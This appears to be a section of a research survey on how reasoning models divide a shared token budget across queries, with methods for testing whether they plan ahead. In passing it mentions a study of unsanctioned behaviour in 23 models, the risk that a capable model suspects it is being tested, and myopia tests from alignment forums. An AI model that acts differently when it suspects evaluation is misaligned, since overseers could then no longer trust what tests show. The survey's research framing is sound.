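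Skipping questions can be reasonable when the budget is too small to attempt them all. Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about the output of short Python functions, under a budget of 3,000 tokens, roughly three times what a typical question takes. In the 20-question version, four models seriously attempted 21% to 23% of the questions, or between four and five. No allocator could have attempted many more using the typical number of tokens per question, so the models should be judged on which questions they chose.

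To judge the models' choices on the mathematics exams, the experimenters had each model try every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens per question. They rated each question by dividing its points by the tokens the model used, and gave it a zero if the answer was wrong. On exams with 10 questions, random point values and the easy questions first, they compared the questions a model attempted with an equal number of the highest-rated ones. The overlap was 59%, the same as chance, while the overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About a third of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed with the 40,960-token budget. Some of those may still have been worth trying, because one failed attempt doesn't prove that the model can't solve a question.

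Fan and colleagues also compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model received each question in its own prompt with $B/N$ tokens, where $B$ is the budget and $N$ the number of questions. In exams with 5 questions, the shared budget scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average. With 10 questions the two scored nearly the same, and with 20 the shared budget was worse for all seven models, by 5.0 points on average. Separate prompts also prevent the questions from interfering with each other, so poor allocation may not explain all of the difference.

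### Repricing and reversing the same exams

A model that works from top to bottom does well when the order happens to suit it. Under the reversed scheme with easy questions first, the exam begins with the questions that take the fewest tokens and are worth the most. Putting the hard questions first, with everything else unchanged, lowered the scores of the two strongest models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, by an average of 16 and 19 percentage points, respectively. Both kept following the presented order, with correlations near 0.6, and spent early tokens on difficult questions worth very little.

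The open models mostly did not show this loss, and the order in which they solved the questions may explain why. When hard questions came first, all five models followed the presented order less closely when the easy questions carried more points than when the hard ones did. For the largest Qwen3 model, the correlation between solving order and position fell from 0.55 to −0.25, so it tended to start from the end of the exam. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.34 for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, but only from 0.75 to 0.71 for the 7-billion one. The questions and their positions were identical in the two conditions, so apart from noise, the differences must come from the point values.

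The near-zero correlations for random point values therefore understate how much some models respond to points. This is plausibly because the reversed scheme gives models two reasons to choose easy questions, their ease and their higher value, while random values often favor harder questions. The response still doesn't show that models anticipate later questions. Reversing the point values lowers the value of the hard question at the top as well as raising the value of the easy ones below it, so a model might postpone the hard question just because it is worth a single point. Holding the top question's value constant would make the comparison more informative.

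### Front-loading in other models

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, in an order randomized independently of difficulty. The six models in the main comparison include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with thinking mode off. Each model's budget was either 20% or 80% of what it used on such contests without a limit. For every model and budget, accuracy without tools was lower on the sixth problem than on the first.

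The first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of a model's output under the tight budget, depending on the model, and between 16.9% and 23.5% under the looser one, where an equal split would be 16.7%. Front-loading depends strongly on scarcity, as it would for a greedy allocator. Greedy allocation is a weaker explanation for the low end of the range under the tight budget. That budget covers only about 1.2 problems at a model's usual length, so a model that used just a fifth of it on the first problem must have cut its early work short. Either pacing or foresight could produce this.

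Front-loading may have causes other than an exhausted budget. *R-Horizon* (2025) tested chains of problems in which each problem needs the answer to the one before, with a limit of 64,000 tokens meant to be high enough not to matter. It reports that DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models distilled from it still concentrated their tokens on early problems. The two larger models did better with hard problems first, the opposite of the result in the exams. The proposed explanation is that hard problems then received more of the early effort. A chain counted as correct only if every answer was right, so a model had nothing to gain by skipping a hard problem, whereas skipping was often the best choice in the exams. Hard-first order therefore hurts only when tokens are scarce and partial success counts.

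### Lack of foresight or lack of ability

A model may allocate its budget badly because it ignores later questions, because it takes them into account but judges them poorly, or because it judges them well but fails to stop when it should. All three failures could produce the same position effect, so shuffling alone cannot distinguish them.

Fan and colleagues added an instruction telling the models that questions differ in difficulty and in the reasoning they need, and asking them to plan their compute use to maximize the total score. With this instruction, the open models seriously attempted 54% of the questions in 20-question exams, up from 40%. Their priorities barely changed. The correlation between solving order and question position went from 0.64 to 0.60, and the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. A hint that the models could skip questions raised the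 share seriously attempted only to 45%, and a hint to recheck answers did not help.

The instruction didn't work for every model. DeepSeek-V4 Flash went from attempting 23% of the questions to 33%, but Pro went from 29% to 27%, and its solving order became more sequential. Where planning did help, the models spread their effort over more of the exam, so they can hold back on early questions, and their default behaviour comes partly from not trying to. But this looks more like pacing than foresight, because an allocator can spread tokens without comparing any questions, for example by dividing the budget by the number of questions that remain.

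*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) separated planning from solving. Each model first attempted every problem individually, and the study recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. The model then received a pool of about 30 problems and a budget equal to some fraction of the recorded total. Without feedback, it had to commit to an ordered list of the problems it would attempt and a token allocation for each. The study tested 20 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and expert knowledge. Ten of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations.

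No model actually carried out its plan in the main evaluation. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored each plan against the recorded results under two rules:

- **Advisory:** each problem costs what it cost when the model solved it alone, whatever the plan allocated. The problem earns its point if the recorded answer was correct. Scoring stops at the first problem that costs more than the remaining budget.
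- **Enforced:** each problem costs exactly what the plan allocated. It earns its point only if the recorded answer was correct and the allocation was at least as large as the recorded cost. Scoring stops when the next allocation exceeds the remaining budget.

Efficiency compares a plan with two references:

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\text{plan}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}} - V_{\text{random}}}.$$

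$V_{\text{plan}}$ is the number of points the plan earns. $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average for 1,000 random orders, and $V_{\text{oracle}}$ is the best possible result for a planner with access to every recorded outcome and the compute it took. If the oracle earns 12 points and random orders average 7, a plan that earns 7.5 points has an efficiency of 0.1, and one that earns 4 has an efficiency of −0.6.

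Those were also the measured averages. With half the recorded total as the budget, mean efficiency was 0.10 under the advisory rule and −0.60 under the enforced one. Plans missed 50% of the oracle's points under the advisory rule and 88% under the enforced one. The models chose and ordered problems slightly better than chance, but their allocations were very poor.

The −0.60 figure makes the enforced plans look worse than they would in a fair comparison, because Al Nazi and Roy Dipta used the advisory rule to compute the random reference in both cases. The random planner therefore never had to estimate how much compute a query would use. The share of missed points is not affected by this problem and is still very high.

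Most of the damage came from underestimating how much compute problems needed. In the half-budget plans, 80% of the selected problems received less compute than their recorded use, typically about a quarter of it. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept a plan's problems, order and budget but replaced each allocation with the recorded use plus 20%, they recovered 89% of the gap between the two rules. Even an equal split among the selected problems recovered 57%.

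Two further results suggest that the models struggle with forecasting rather than with making tradeoffs. When the budget was large enough to cover the recorded token use of every problem, so that none had to be sacrificed for another, plans still missed 82% of the oracle's points under the enforced rule. When a pool contained only problems the model had already solved, efficiency under the enforced rule was negative in 66 of 71 cases. In those pools, the models put whichever of two problems took fewer tokens first 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They had some sense of which problems would take fewer tokens but were poor at predicting how many each would take.

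A model also has to keep to its plan. In a separate experiment, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta told three models how many tokens they had allocated to each problem, then had them solve the problems again. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within its allocation 36.6% of the time, compared with 16.0% for GLM 5.1 and 6.0% for Kimi K2.5. Accuracy still rose for all three. This suggests that the recorded token counts imperfectly predict what a model would do under a limit, and that the enforced rule may reject some plans that would have worked.

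*R^3-Bench* contains evidence that solving ability is not the main obstacle. Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, with a generous budget. In 9 of 12 combinations of model, domain and setting, accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points compared with seeing the problem alone, and the average loss was 1.1 points. The presence of other problems therefore explains little of the shortfall. They also calculated how many problems a model could have solved if it had divided the same budget according to its success rates on single problems. Without tools, this was an average of 1.16 more problems per contest than it actually solved.

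Wang and colleagues also tested a rule, enforced by the surrounding software, that a model using tools had to take one step on every problem before taking a second step on any. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on programming contests, this raised the average number of solved problems from 2.60 to 4.10. Following the rule requires no foresight, so the model already had the ability to solve those extra problems. On abstract reasoning, however, the average for Tencent's Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Programming problems allow low-compute tests that show whether an attempt is going well, but on other tasks a brief look may just use up the budget.

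These results make a negative finding from a shuffling experiment hard to interpret. An allocator might account for later queries every time, but if it underestimates the tokens they need by a factor of four, it will not save tokens for them, and its token counts could match those of a greedy allocator. Before concluding that an allocator lacks foresight, an experimenter should have it predict how many tokens each query needs, or state those numbers in the prompt and check whether the allocation changes.

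### Visible questions and untrained models

In all these experiments the model could read every question before it started. An allocator in a service where queries arrive one at a time has less information, so the failure to prioritize is more striking here. But a model that sees every question can also choose the order in which it solves them, and the experimenter randomizes only their order in the prompt. If the model postpones questions that seem to need a lot of compute, the compute needed for the "following" queries depends on its own choices, and $\delta$ no longer measures a response to something the experimenter controlled. A better design would fix the solving order and still let the model see all the questions in advance.

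Fan and colleagues did not estimate a separate effect of later questions. They controlled for difficulty ratings rather than for the identity of each question, which was enough to establish that position matters. Their experiment shows that these models usually behave like sequential solvers, but it doesn't rule out a small anticipation effect.

None of the three shared-budget studies shows that its models were trained with a shared budget. Training that rewards one answer at a time does not reward saving tokens for the next question. The results are therefore best seen as a baseline for ordinary reasoning models, and an allocator trained on sequences might behave quite differently. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026), discussed later in the comparison of training methods, measures order effects against a fixed easy-to-hard sequence.

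The training experiment in *R-Horizon* comes close to filling this gap. It used reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model with two chained problems per prompt, and rewarded only the final answer. On pairs of problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the trained model scored 34.1%, compared with 16.7% after the same kind of training on single problems. It also wrote shorter responses to multi-problem prompts and, according to *R-Horizon*, divided its tokens among the problems more sensibly. However, the training limit of 40,000 tokens was high enough that most responses were not cut off. The model could therefore earn the reward by working more efficiently on each problem, without learning to use fewer tokens on one problem to leave more for the next.

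## Changing only what comes later

Shuffling changes both what comes before a query and what comes after it. A cleaner experiment runs the system twice with the same earlier queries, the same current query and the same remaining budget, and changes only the later queries or only the prompt's description of them. If the current query gets 2,400 tokens in one run and 1,900 in the other, and the gap persists over many such pairs, nothing earlier can explain it.

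Let $h$ be the history, $q$ the current query, $b$ the remaining budget, and $f$ and $f'$ two versions of what follows. With $T$ the number of tokens that the system spends on $q$, the anticipation effect is

$$A(q) = \mathbb{E}[T \mid h,q,b,f'] - \mathbb{E}[T \mid h,q,b,f].$$

To estimate it, the experimenter runs query $i$ under both versions, computes the difference $D_i = T_i(f') - T_i(f)$, and averages over queries. A negative average means the system uses less compute when $f'$ follows than when $f$ does.

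The simplest arrangement puts the current query first and has the system submit its answer before it starts on anything else. The experimenter can then read the token count directly instead of reconstructing it from labels in the text, as was necessary in the exam experiments. The run can also stop there, since nobody needs the later answers. If the model can see the later queries, it may start working on them before it answers the current one. The experimenter should count those tokens separately, because they inflate the count for the current query and can hide a real reduction.

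### Difficulty, value and number

Difficulty is awkward to vary because very easy and very hard later queries can have the same effect on an allocator. In the earlier three-query example, a forward-looking allocator raises query A from 4 units to 8 when B and C become unsolvable, and it would do the same if B and C needed only 1 unit each. Comparing trivial later queries with unsolvable ones would therefore show no effect in the kind of allocator the test is meant to detect. At least one version of the test needs later queries that require a lot of computation and benefit from it.

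Changes to the later queries' point values are easier to interpret. Raising these values scales up $V$ in the earlier formula, $p(t) + V(B_t - t)$, which never raises the best amount to spend now. Spending on the current query should therefore stay the same or fall. The two prompts also differ by only a few digits. Unlike the repricing in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, this change leaves the current query's points fixed.

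Adding later queries usually makes tokens scarcer, but the best response can reverse as more are added. In the simulated routing case, the right first choice switched twice as the number of tasks grew. Removing all later queries should free the whole budget for the current one, but it also changes the prompt more than any other variation, so it needs the most careful controls.

### Controls for the text itself

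Extra text in a prompt can shorten a model's reasoning even when the model has no reason to save tokens. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level problems under several conditions. One condition added a second, independent problem to the prompt, and another put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before the problem. The models could use up to 80,000 reasoning tokens and rarely reached that limit. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per problem.

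| Model | Problem alone | With a second problem | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 20,165 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 5,635 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 17,408 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 13,653 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 19,630 | 23,380 |

For Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b, Shakespeare shortened the reasoning more than a second problem did, even though a play gives the model no later problem to save tokens for. For the other three models, the second problem had the larger effect, although it was far shorter than the Shakespeare text. That could be a sign of anticipation, but it could also be carryover, because the figures in that column are half the total for both problems and would also fall if working on the first problem made the model briefer on the second.

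The lost tokens came mostly from checking. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner with the filler, and its reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues also took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of these continuations without filler and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler, although the reasoning up to that point was the same. A forward-looking allocator would probably drop the same checks first, so an experimenter can't tell the two causes apart by which part of the reasoning got shorter.

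The first control therefore replaces the later queries with filler of the same length. *Reasoning Shift* put its filler before the problem, but an anticipation test should put it after the current query, where the later queries would be. The subject of the filler may matter less than its presence. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the Shakespeare text with mathematical lemmas and proofs, Qwen3.5-27B used 15,465 tokens and gpt-oss-120b used 11,055, slightly fewer than with Shakespeare.

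Filler doesn't look like a set of questions, though, and a model may write more briefly whenever its prompt resembles an exam. A stricter control keeps the later queries word for word but makes them worth zero points, which removes only the reason to save compute for them. This works only if the model uses the point values. The experimenter can check by letting some runs continue past the first query. If the model uses as much compute on the worthless queries as it would on valuable ones, a null result on the first query means little.

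Another control changes details of the later queries that don't affect how many tokens they need, such as the names in a word problem or the month it was written. An allocator that plans should ignore these changes. If they shift token counts as much as changes in point values do, the system is probably reacting to wording. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues used a similar contrast in *Propensity Inference* to study unsanctioned behaviour in 23 language models. They varied twelve features of the models' environment, six strategic and six not, to see how far strategic considerations explained the models' behaviour.

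False announcements separate the effect of what a system is told about later queries from the effect of the queries themselves. For example, the prompt might include an announcement of four hard queries when none follow. Since the system handles the current query before it receives any later ones, a false announcement should have the same effect on that query as a true one. Keeping the announcement the same and changing only the hidden later queries is a check for leaks. The difference in tokens spent on the current query should be zero, and any other result points to a fault in the experiment.

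If the announcements are false, a system with a memory file may learn to disregard them, and a capable model may suspect a test. Experimenters can avoid both problems by drawing the later queries at random and truthfully announcing what they drew. The comparison is still fair because the later queries are assigned at random.

### Visible, announced or predictable

How a system learns about the later queries affects what a positive result means.

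When the full text is visible, the system has the most information, but it must estimate for itself how many tokens each query needs. The plans in *TRIAGE* show that models can do this badly. Seeing later queries can also help the model answer the current one. If query 2 uses the same method as query 1, or states a fact that query 1 needs, the model may finish query 1 sooner even if it isn't saving tokens for query 2. The later queries should therefore come from a different topic, or at least be equally related to the current query in both versions.

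An announcement removes most of these problems. "Four more questions follow, each worth 5 points and likely to need about 3,000 tokens" is short and easy to match for length, and the system does not have to estimate the points or tokens itself. A positive result then shows only that the system can use a forecast it receives, not that it can make one. The model may also read an announcement such as "Four hard questions follow" as a request to be quick. Announcing the same four questions at zero points helps to separate this effect from planning, because the hint about pace remains but the system has no reason to save tokens for those questions.

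The hardest case for an allocator, and the most informative about learned foresight, is when it can predict later queries only from cues. Suppose developers train an allocator on sequences in which a neutral label on the first query, say "set K" or "set M", predicts whether the rest will need many tokens. At test time, the experimenter attaches each label to the same first query and compares how many tokens the allocator assigns to it. The labels themselves could cause a difference, so the developers should train a second copy of the allocator with the opposite pairing. If the effect reverses in that copy, it came from what the labels predicted during training.

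Even then, the allocator may have learned to stop early on K as a habit, without predicting anything about the later queries. To check, the experimenter can announce that the later queries no longer count. If the habit is tied to the label, the allocator should still stop early on K.

### How many pairs the test needs

Token counts vary from run to run, so one pair shows very little. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks for language models, includes a formula for the smallest effect that a paired comparison can reliably detect. Solved for the number of pairs, it becomes

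$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $\delta$ is the effect to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.960 and 0.842. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1,500 tokens and the effect is 200 tokens, then

$$n = \left(\frac{2.802 \times 1500}{200}\right)^2 \approx 440.$$

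An effect half as large would need four times as many pairs.

With 80% power, a real effect of that size gives a significant result in four experiments out of five. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that smaller effects are still detectable, but an experiment is more likely to miss them. With 440 pairs, an effect of 140 tokens has about an even chance of detection. A null result is also somewhat informative, because the 95% confidence interval extends about 140 tokens either side of the estimate. An estimated average difference of 10 tokens would rule out a saving of 200, but not one of 100.

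Pairing is what makes the number manageable. If token counts have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both versions and a correlation of $\rho$ across queries, then

$$\sigma_D = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

A spread of 5,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.955 give the 1,500 used above. With different queries in each version, the same test would need about 9,800 queries per version. The 2 under the root is easy to leave out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how this happens with ordinary sample-size calculators. A user takes the output for a single condition, multiplies it by $1-\rho$, and gets half the pairs needed. Here, that mistake would give 220 pairs and a power of about 51%.

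Repeated runs can reduce $\sigma_D$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between questions from the randomness in a model's answers to the same question, and only the latter shrinks with resampling. For token differences, with $K$ runs of each version,

$$\sigma_D^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{2\omega^2}{K},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect across queries and $\omega$ is that of repeated runs on one query. If $\tau$ is 500 and $\omega$ is 1,000, a single run of each version gives the familiar 1,500. Four runs of each give 866, and the number of queries falls from about 440 to about 150. The total number of runs rises from roughly 880 to 1,180, so this is worthwhile mainly when good queries are harder to find than computing time. Lowering the model's sampling temperature, which makes its output less random, looks like a cheaper fix. Miller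 advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study.

The formula also assumes independent pairs. If an experimenter builds 440 pairs from 20 queries with 22 different futures each, the pairs from one query are related, and the analysis should group them. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that grouping related questions tripled the standard error. Token counts are usually skewed, so a few very long runs can dominate an average. The experimenter can reduce their influence by taking logarithms, which turns the effect into a percentage, or by using a test based on ranks, as Rodionov and colleagues did.

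### Several questions in one prompt

The nearest published evidence comes from experiments that put several questions in one prompt for other reasons. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) studied batch prompting, which groups questions to save money. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 100 questions from each of 13 benchmarks, in batches of 1, 5, 10 and 15. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,973 reasoning tokens on a question alone, 1,261 per question in batches of 5, and 689 in batches of 15. Its average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 79.4%. The results for o1 were similar.

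A drop of 77% is far larger than the 200 tokens in the example, but it does not by itself show that the model uses fewer tokens on each question to leave more for the rest. The figure is an average over the whole batch, and in a batch of 15, every question but the first has others before it. Srivastava and colleagues report that models carried patterns over from earlier questions to later ones. All the questions in a batch came from the same benchmark, which makes such carryover easy. The first question would be more informative because no other question precedes it, but its prompt is still longer than for a single question and has the format of a list.

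Some of the savings also came from questions on which the model reasons for far too long when it sees them alone. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer within a few hundred tokens, kept second-guessing it for more than 5,000, and timed out without answering. Batching stopped this kind of second-guessing, and it could do so without any tradeoff between questions. Srivastava and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the overall effect but don't test them against each other: pressure from the shared context, imitation of a brief first answer, and an implication of the batch format that no single question deserves exhaustive work. Only the first resembles anticipation, and it is equally consistent with a general habit of writing less per item in long lists.

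In one of their comparisons, on a number puzzle called the Game of 24, telling DeepSeek-R1 to think for no more than 100 tokens reduced its average from 2,301 tokens to 1,256, while batches of 15 reduced it to 171. If an explicit limit has less effect than the format of the prompt, an announcement about later queries may have a much smaller effect, and a small mismatch in format could hide it.

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) came closer to the right measurement. They joined consecutive questions from seven benchmarks into prompts of up to twelve, told 34 models to answer them one by one, and rotated the questions so that each appeared once in every position. For competition problems, they split the responses by hand and counted the reasoning tokens for each position. The models that performed well on multi-problem prompts, including DeepSeek-R1, used fewer tokens on the first problem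 when others followed it than when it was alone. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 performed badly on these prompts and often overthought the first problem.

Pan and colleagues describe the stronger models' behaviour as adaptive allocation that leaves room for later questions. Nothing precedes the first problem, so carryover can't explain the tokens saved on it. Prompt length and format still could, since both differ between a prompt with one problem and a prompt with five. DeepSeek-R1 also often omitted later questions, which would be surprising if it had saved tokens for them.

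Because the rotation always joins consecutive questions, a given first question has the same followers every time at a given prompt length, so the results can't be used to compare easy and hard followers for the same first question. A second run with the benchmark in a different order would allow this comparison. The format and number of questions could stay the same, and the experimenter would only have to match the easy and hard followers in length.

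### A steering test for language models

Murphy and Megan's proposal on the Alignment Forum applies the same idea within a single answer. They call a language model myopic if it produces each token only to do well on that token, and non-myopic if it accepts a worse token now for a better result over the whole text. They expected fine-tuning on complete answers to encourage non-myopic behavior.

Murphy and Megan prompted a model to choose at random between two options, labelled A and B. One option was a harmless greeting, and the other contained insults and false claims. The labels are neutral, so a model that doesn't plan past the next token might give both the same probability, while one that takes the later text into account might give the label for the insults a lower probability. They compared the probabilities of the two labels over 1,088 such prompts, and over 1,122 control prompts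 in which both options were harmless or both were toxic.

Three of four InstructGPT models, early versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, steered away from the toxic option. The fourth did not clearly do so, and the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. On the control prompts, the fine-tuned models split almost evenly between the options. The prompts combined about 32 pairs of options with about 25 templates, so they provide somewhat weaker evidence than a thousand independent prompts would, and Murphy and Megan advise readers to widen the error bars.

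They also came to doubt their own interpretation of the result. The toxic text was already in the prompt, right beside its label, so a model could learn to avoid labels that appear next to insults without anticipating anything. Later queries cause the same problem in an allocation test, where hard-looking text may change the token count just by being in the prompt.

Their follow-up experiment keeps the toxic text in the prompt and varies whether the model will have to repeat it. In some prompts, the model can answer with just "A". In others, a coin comes up heads or tails and the model must say the whole sentence paired with the result. Stronger steering in the second case would be evidence of non-myopia, while equal steering would suggest that the association with the label is enough to explain the steering. The post describes the experiment as under way and gives no results.

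The equivalent for an allocator would keep the later queries in the prompt and vary whether the system has to answer them. One version might tell the system that all five questions share a budget, and the other that a colleague will answer the last four. In *R^3-Bench*, Wang and colleagues used half of this arrangement by showing models six problems and asking for only one, but they measured accuracy. The difference between the two versions in tokens used on the first question would be close to a pure anticipation effect.

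### Imitating a planner

A language model can behave like a planner because the text it is continuing describes one. If a transcript is introduced as a conversation with an assistant that never says anything offensive, even a model trained only to predict text should avoid toxic replies, because the transcript is likely to continue without them. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, raises this as a central obstacle. It proposes a game in which a system plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past and future selves, so that cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it at the next step. A language model might cooperate because it is simulating an agent that cares about consequences, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the behavior comes from that simulation or from a disposition of the model itself.

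The objection applies directly to reasoning models with a shared budget. Their training data contains a lot of advice about exams, including not to spend too long on the first question. A model told that five questions follow may simply imitate that advice. The objection applies much less to a separate controller that outputs only a number, unless its developers built it on a pretrained language model.

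One reply in the discussion is to test far from the training data, where a model can't rely on simple imitation, for example in an invented language. For an allocator, the experimenter could invent rules that no exam has. Queries marked with one made-up word might use up twice as much of the budget, or tokens saved on a query marked with another might be lost. A model following exam advice would hurry in either case. An allocator that works out the consequences should save tokens when queries of the first kind are coming, and not on queries of the second kind. This result would rule out copied exam advice, but not a model that simulates a planner well enough to apply new rules.

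The post's preferred test is to fine-tune the model in the test environment with rewards for the immediate step only. Cooperation then lowers the model's reward, so cooperation that came only from imitation should fade, and cooperation that persisted would be more worrying. For an allocator, this would mean showing it several queries but rewarding only the score on the current one, minus a fixed penalty per token. Such training could remove real foresight as well as imitation, so if the effect disappeared, the test would not show which had caused it. A system may also fail the test without any hidden aim. The post mentions that one form of Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, can produce systems that act on later consequences even when it is set to value only the immediate reward.

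Whether the model planned or only imitated a planner makes no difference to a user whose question got 800 tokens instead of 3,000 because others were waiting. The allocation depended on the later queries either way, and a paired test measures that dependence. The distinction does matter for predicting how the system will behave elsewhere. An imitated exam strategy may disappear when the prompt no longer looks like an exam, whereas a strategy learned through shared-budget training could carry over to any setting where queries share a token budget. Experimenters can test this by presenting the same pairs as an exam, a list of support tickets and a queue of programming tasks, and comparing the anticipation effect across the three.

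## Intervening on the state that queries share

Saving tokens on one query can help a later one only if the savings carry over. The experiments so far let savings carry over and changed the queries. An experimenter can also keep the queries the same and prevent savings from carrying over, for example by telling the system that unused tokens expire before the next query arrives. A system that was saving tokens for later queries should then stop saving them.

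### Four channels and how to tamper with them

Queries can share at least four kinds of state: a budget counter, the context, memory files and the network's weights. The context includes text and cached activations, which are intermediate results that a language model stores for each token to avoid recomputing them. The weights link queries when a system updates them as it works, so the network that handles query 7 differs slightly from the one that handled query 6.

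An experimenter can clamp a state (hold it at a fixed value whatever the system does), erase it, falsify it, or swap it with the state of a second stream of queries running in parallel.

| Channel | Clamp | Erase | Swap | Falsify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget counter | Show 10,000 tokens before every query | Remove the counter | Exchange the two balances | Show 10,000 when 50,000 remain |
| Context | Start every query from the same transcript | Start from an empty one | Continue the other stream's transcript | Edit an earlier answer |
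| Memory file | Restore the same file each time | Delete it | Exchange the files | Insert a wrong note |
| Weights | Block all updates | Restore the original weights | Exchange the updated weights | Update on wrong feedback |

Changing the counter needs care because the number the model reads is separate from the limit the software enforces. Lowering only the displayed number tests whether the model responds to it. If only the enforced limit is lowered, nothing should change until the software cuts the model off.

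Deleting query 1 from the transcript, along with its cached activations, just before query 3 may not fully erase it. The model computed its activations for query 2 while query 1 was still there, so they can still carry information about query 1. Erasing it fully requires recomputing the whole cache from the edited text. Running query 3 once with the old cache and once with the recomputed one also shows how much information travels through the activations alone, since the visible text is identical.

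### Reading the state and investing in it

Most of these interventions detect reading, which means that the current allocation depends on the state left by earlier queries. For instance, a pacing allocator reads the counter. Reading is a carryover effect and doesn't require the system to optimize for later queries. Investing means changing how much compute the system uses on the current query in order to leave a better state for later ones. The system can use fewer tokens so that more remain, or use extra tokens to write notes.

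The decisive test is whether the investment stops once the system knows that the state won't survive. In the notation of the previous section, the effect is

$$I(q) = \mathbb{E}[T \mid h,q,b,\text{kept}] - \mathbb{E}[T \mid h,q,b,\text{discarded}].$$

The effect is negative for a system that saves tokens and positive for one that writes notes. The two effects could nearly cancel in a system that does both, so the experimenter should discard the saved tokens and the notes in separate tests.

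In the earlier example with three queries and 10 units, suppose B and C will draw on a fresh allowance of 6 units, regardless of how much A leaves over. The forward-looking allocator raises A from 4 units to 8, while the greedy, fixed-price and pacing allocators don't change their allocations. Making B and C unsolvable had the same effect, but it changed the queries themselves. This intervention leaves the queries and their value unchanged, so the two prompts can differ by a single sentence about leftover tokens.

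Notes allow a finer test. If writing a note takes 300 tokens and saves 200 on each later query that uses it, the note is worth writing for two such queries but not for one. An allocator that accounts for this should start taking notes when the number of queries with access to the file reaches two.

The system has to know in advance that the file will be discarded. If the experimenter silently deletes it after each query, the system can't respond to the deletion on the first query, and any change on later ones might only be a reaction to the missing notes. Truthfully announcing the deletion beforehand avoids both problems. As a control, the experimenter can announce the deletion of something useless, such as a log that nobody reads.

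If note-taking continues after the announcement, it may be a habit. The notes may also help with the current query, for example by recording intermediate results. A run with no memory file gives a baseline for measuring that benefit.

A model can also predict the future without investing in it. In the discussion of Murphy and Megan's steering test, a commenter pointed out that to choose between "a" and "an", GPT-3 has to anticipate whether the next noun is "tiger" or "orangutan". The reply was that this counts as myopic, because the prediction only serves the current token. Similarly, an allocator that uses query 2 only to help with query 1 isn't investing in query 2.

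### Handing one agent's history to another

A swap can also measure the usefulness of the state a system leaves behind. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten number-guessing games in a row. Each game hides an integer in a wide range, but all the targets come from a restricted set or range that the agent can discover only through play. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on single games and another on the total reward over all ten. The second earned an average of 5.78 per sequence, compared with 3.36 for the first.

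To find out why, they let one copy play the first $K$ games and handed its transcript to the other for the rest. Let $R_{\text{tail}}(A \to B)$ be the reward in the remaining games when $A$ plays first and $B$ takes over. Keeping the second player $C$ fixed and replacing the first compares the transcripts that the two copies leave:

$$\text{ExploreGain}_C = \frac{R_{\text{tail}}(\text{CT} \to C) - R_{\text{tail}}(\text{ST} \to C)}{R_{\text{tail}}(\text{ST} \to C)},$$

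where CT is the copy trained across tasks and ST is the copy trained on single tasks. Keeping the first player fixed and replacing the second compares how well they use a transcript. Across four switch points, training on whole sequences improved the remaining reward by 0.7% to 17.4% through better transcripts and by 13% to 30% through better use of them. On this game, the copy trained across tasks was mainly a better reader.

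The smaller gain may not involve investment. In these games the agent learns the target only by finding it, so a copy that wins more often leaves a more informative transcript without giving up any reward. Lower reward in early games in exchange for higher reward later would be evidence of investment, as would a change in play when the agent learns that the transcript won't be passed on.

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRise*, built investment into the training objective. Their model alternates between solving a task and rewriting a document of general skills, and only the document passes to the next task. Solving earns the reward $r_i$ of the current task. Rewriting earns

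$$G_i = \sum_{j=i+1}^{K} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j,$$

the discounted rewards of later tasks, with $\gamma = 0.6$ and three tasks per sequence. After the first task, this is $0.6\,r_2 + 0.36\,r_3$. On simulated household tasks, the model finished training about three percentage points ahead of a variant that saw the same sequences but couldn't pass anything on. At test time, success rose from 83.6% in sequences of two tasks to 87.5% in sequences of six.

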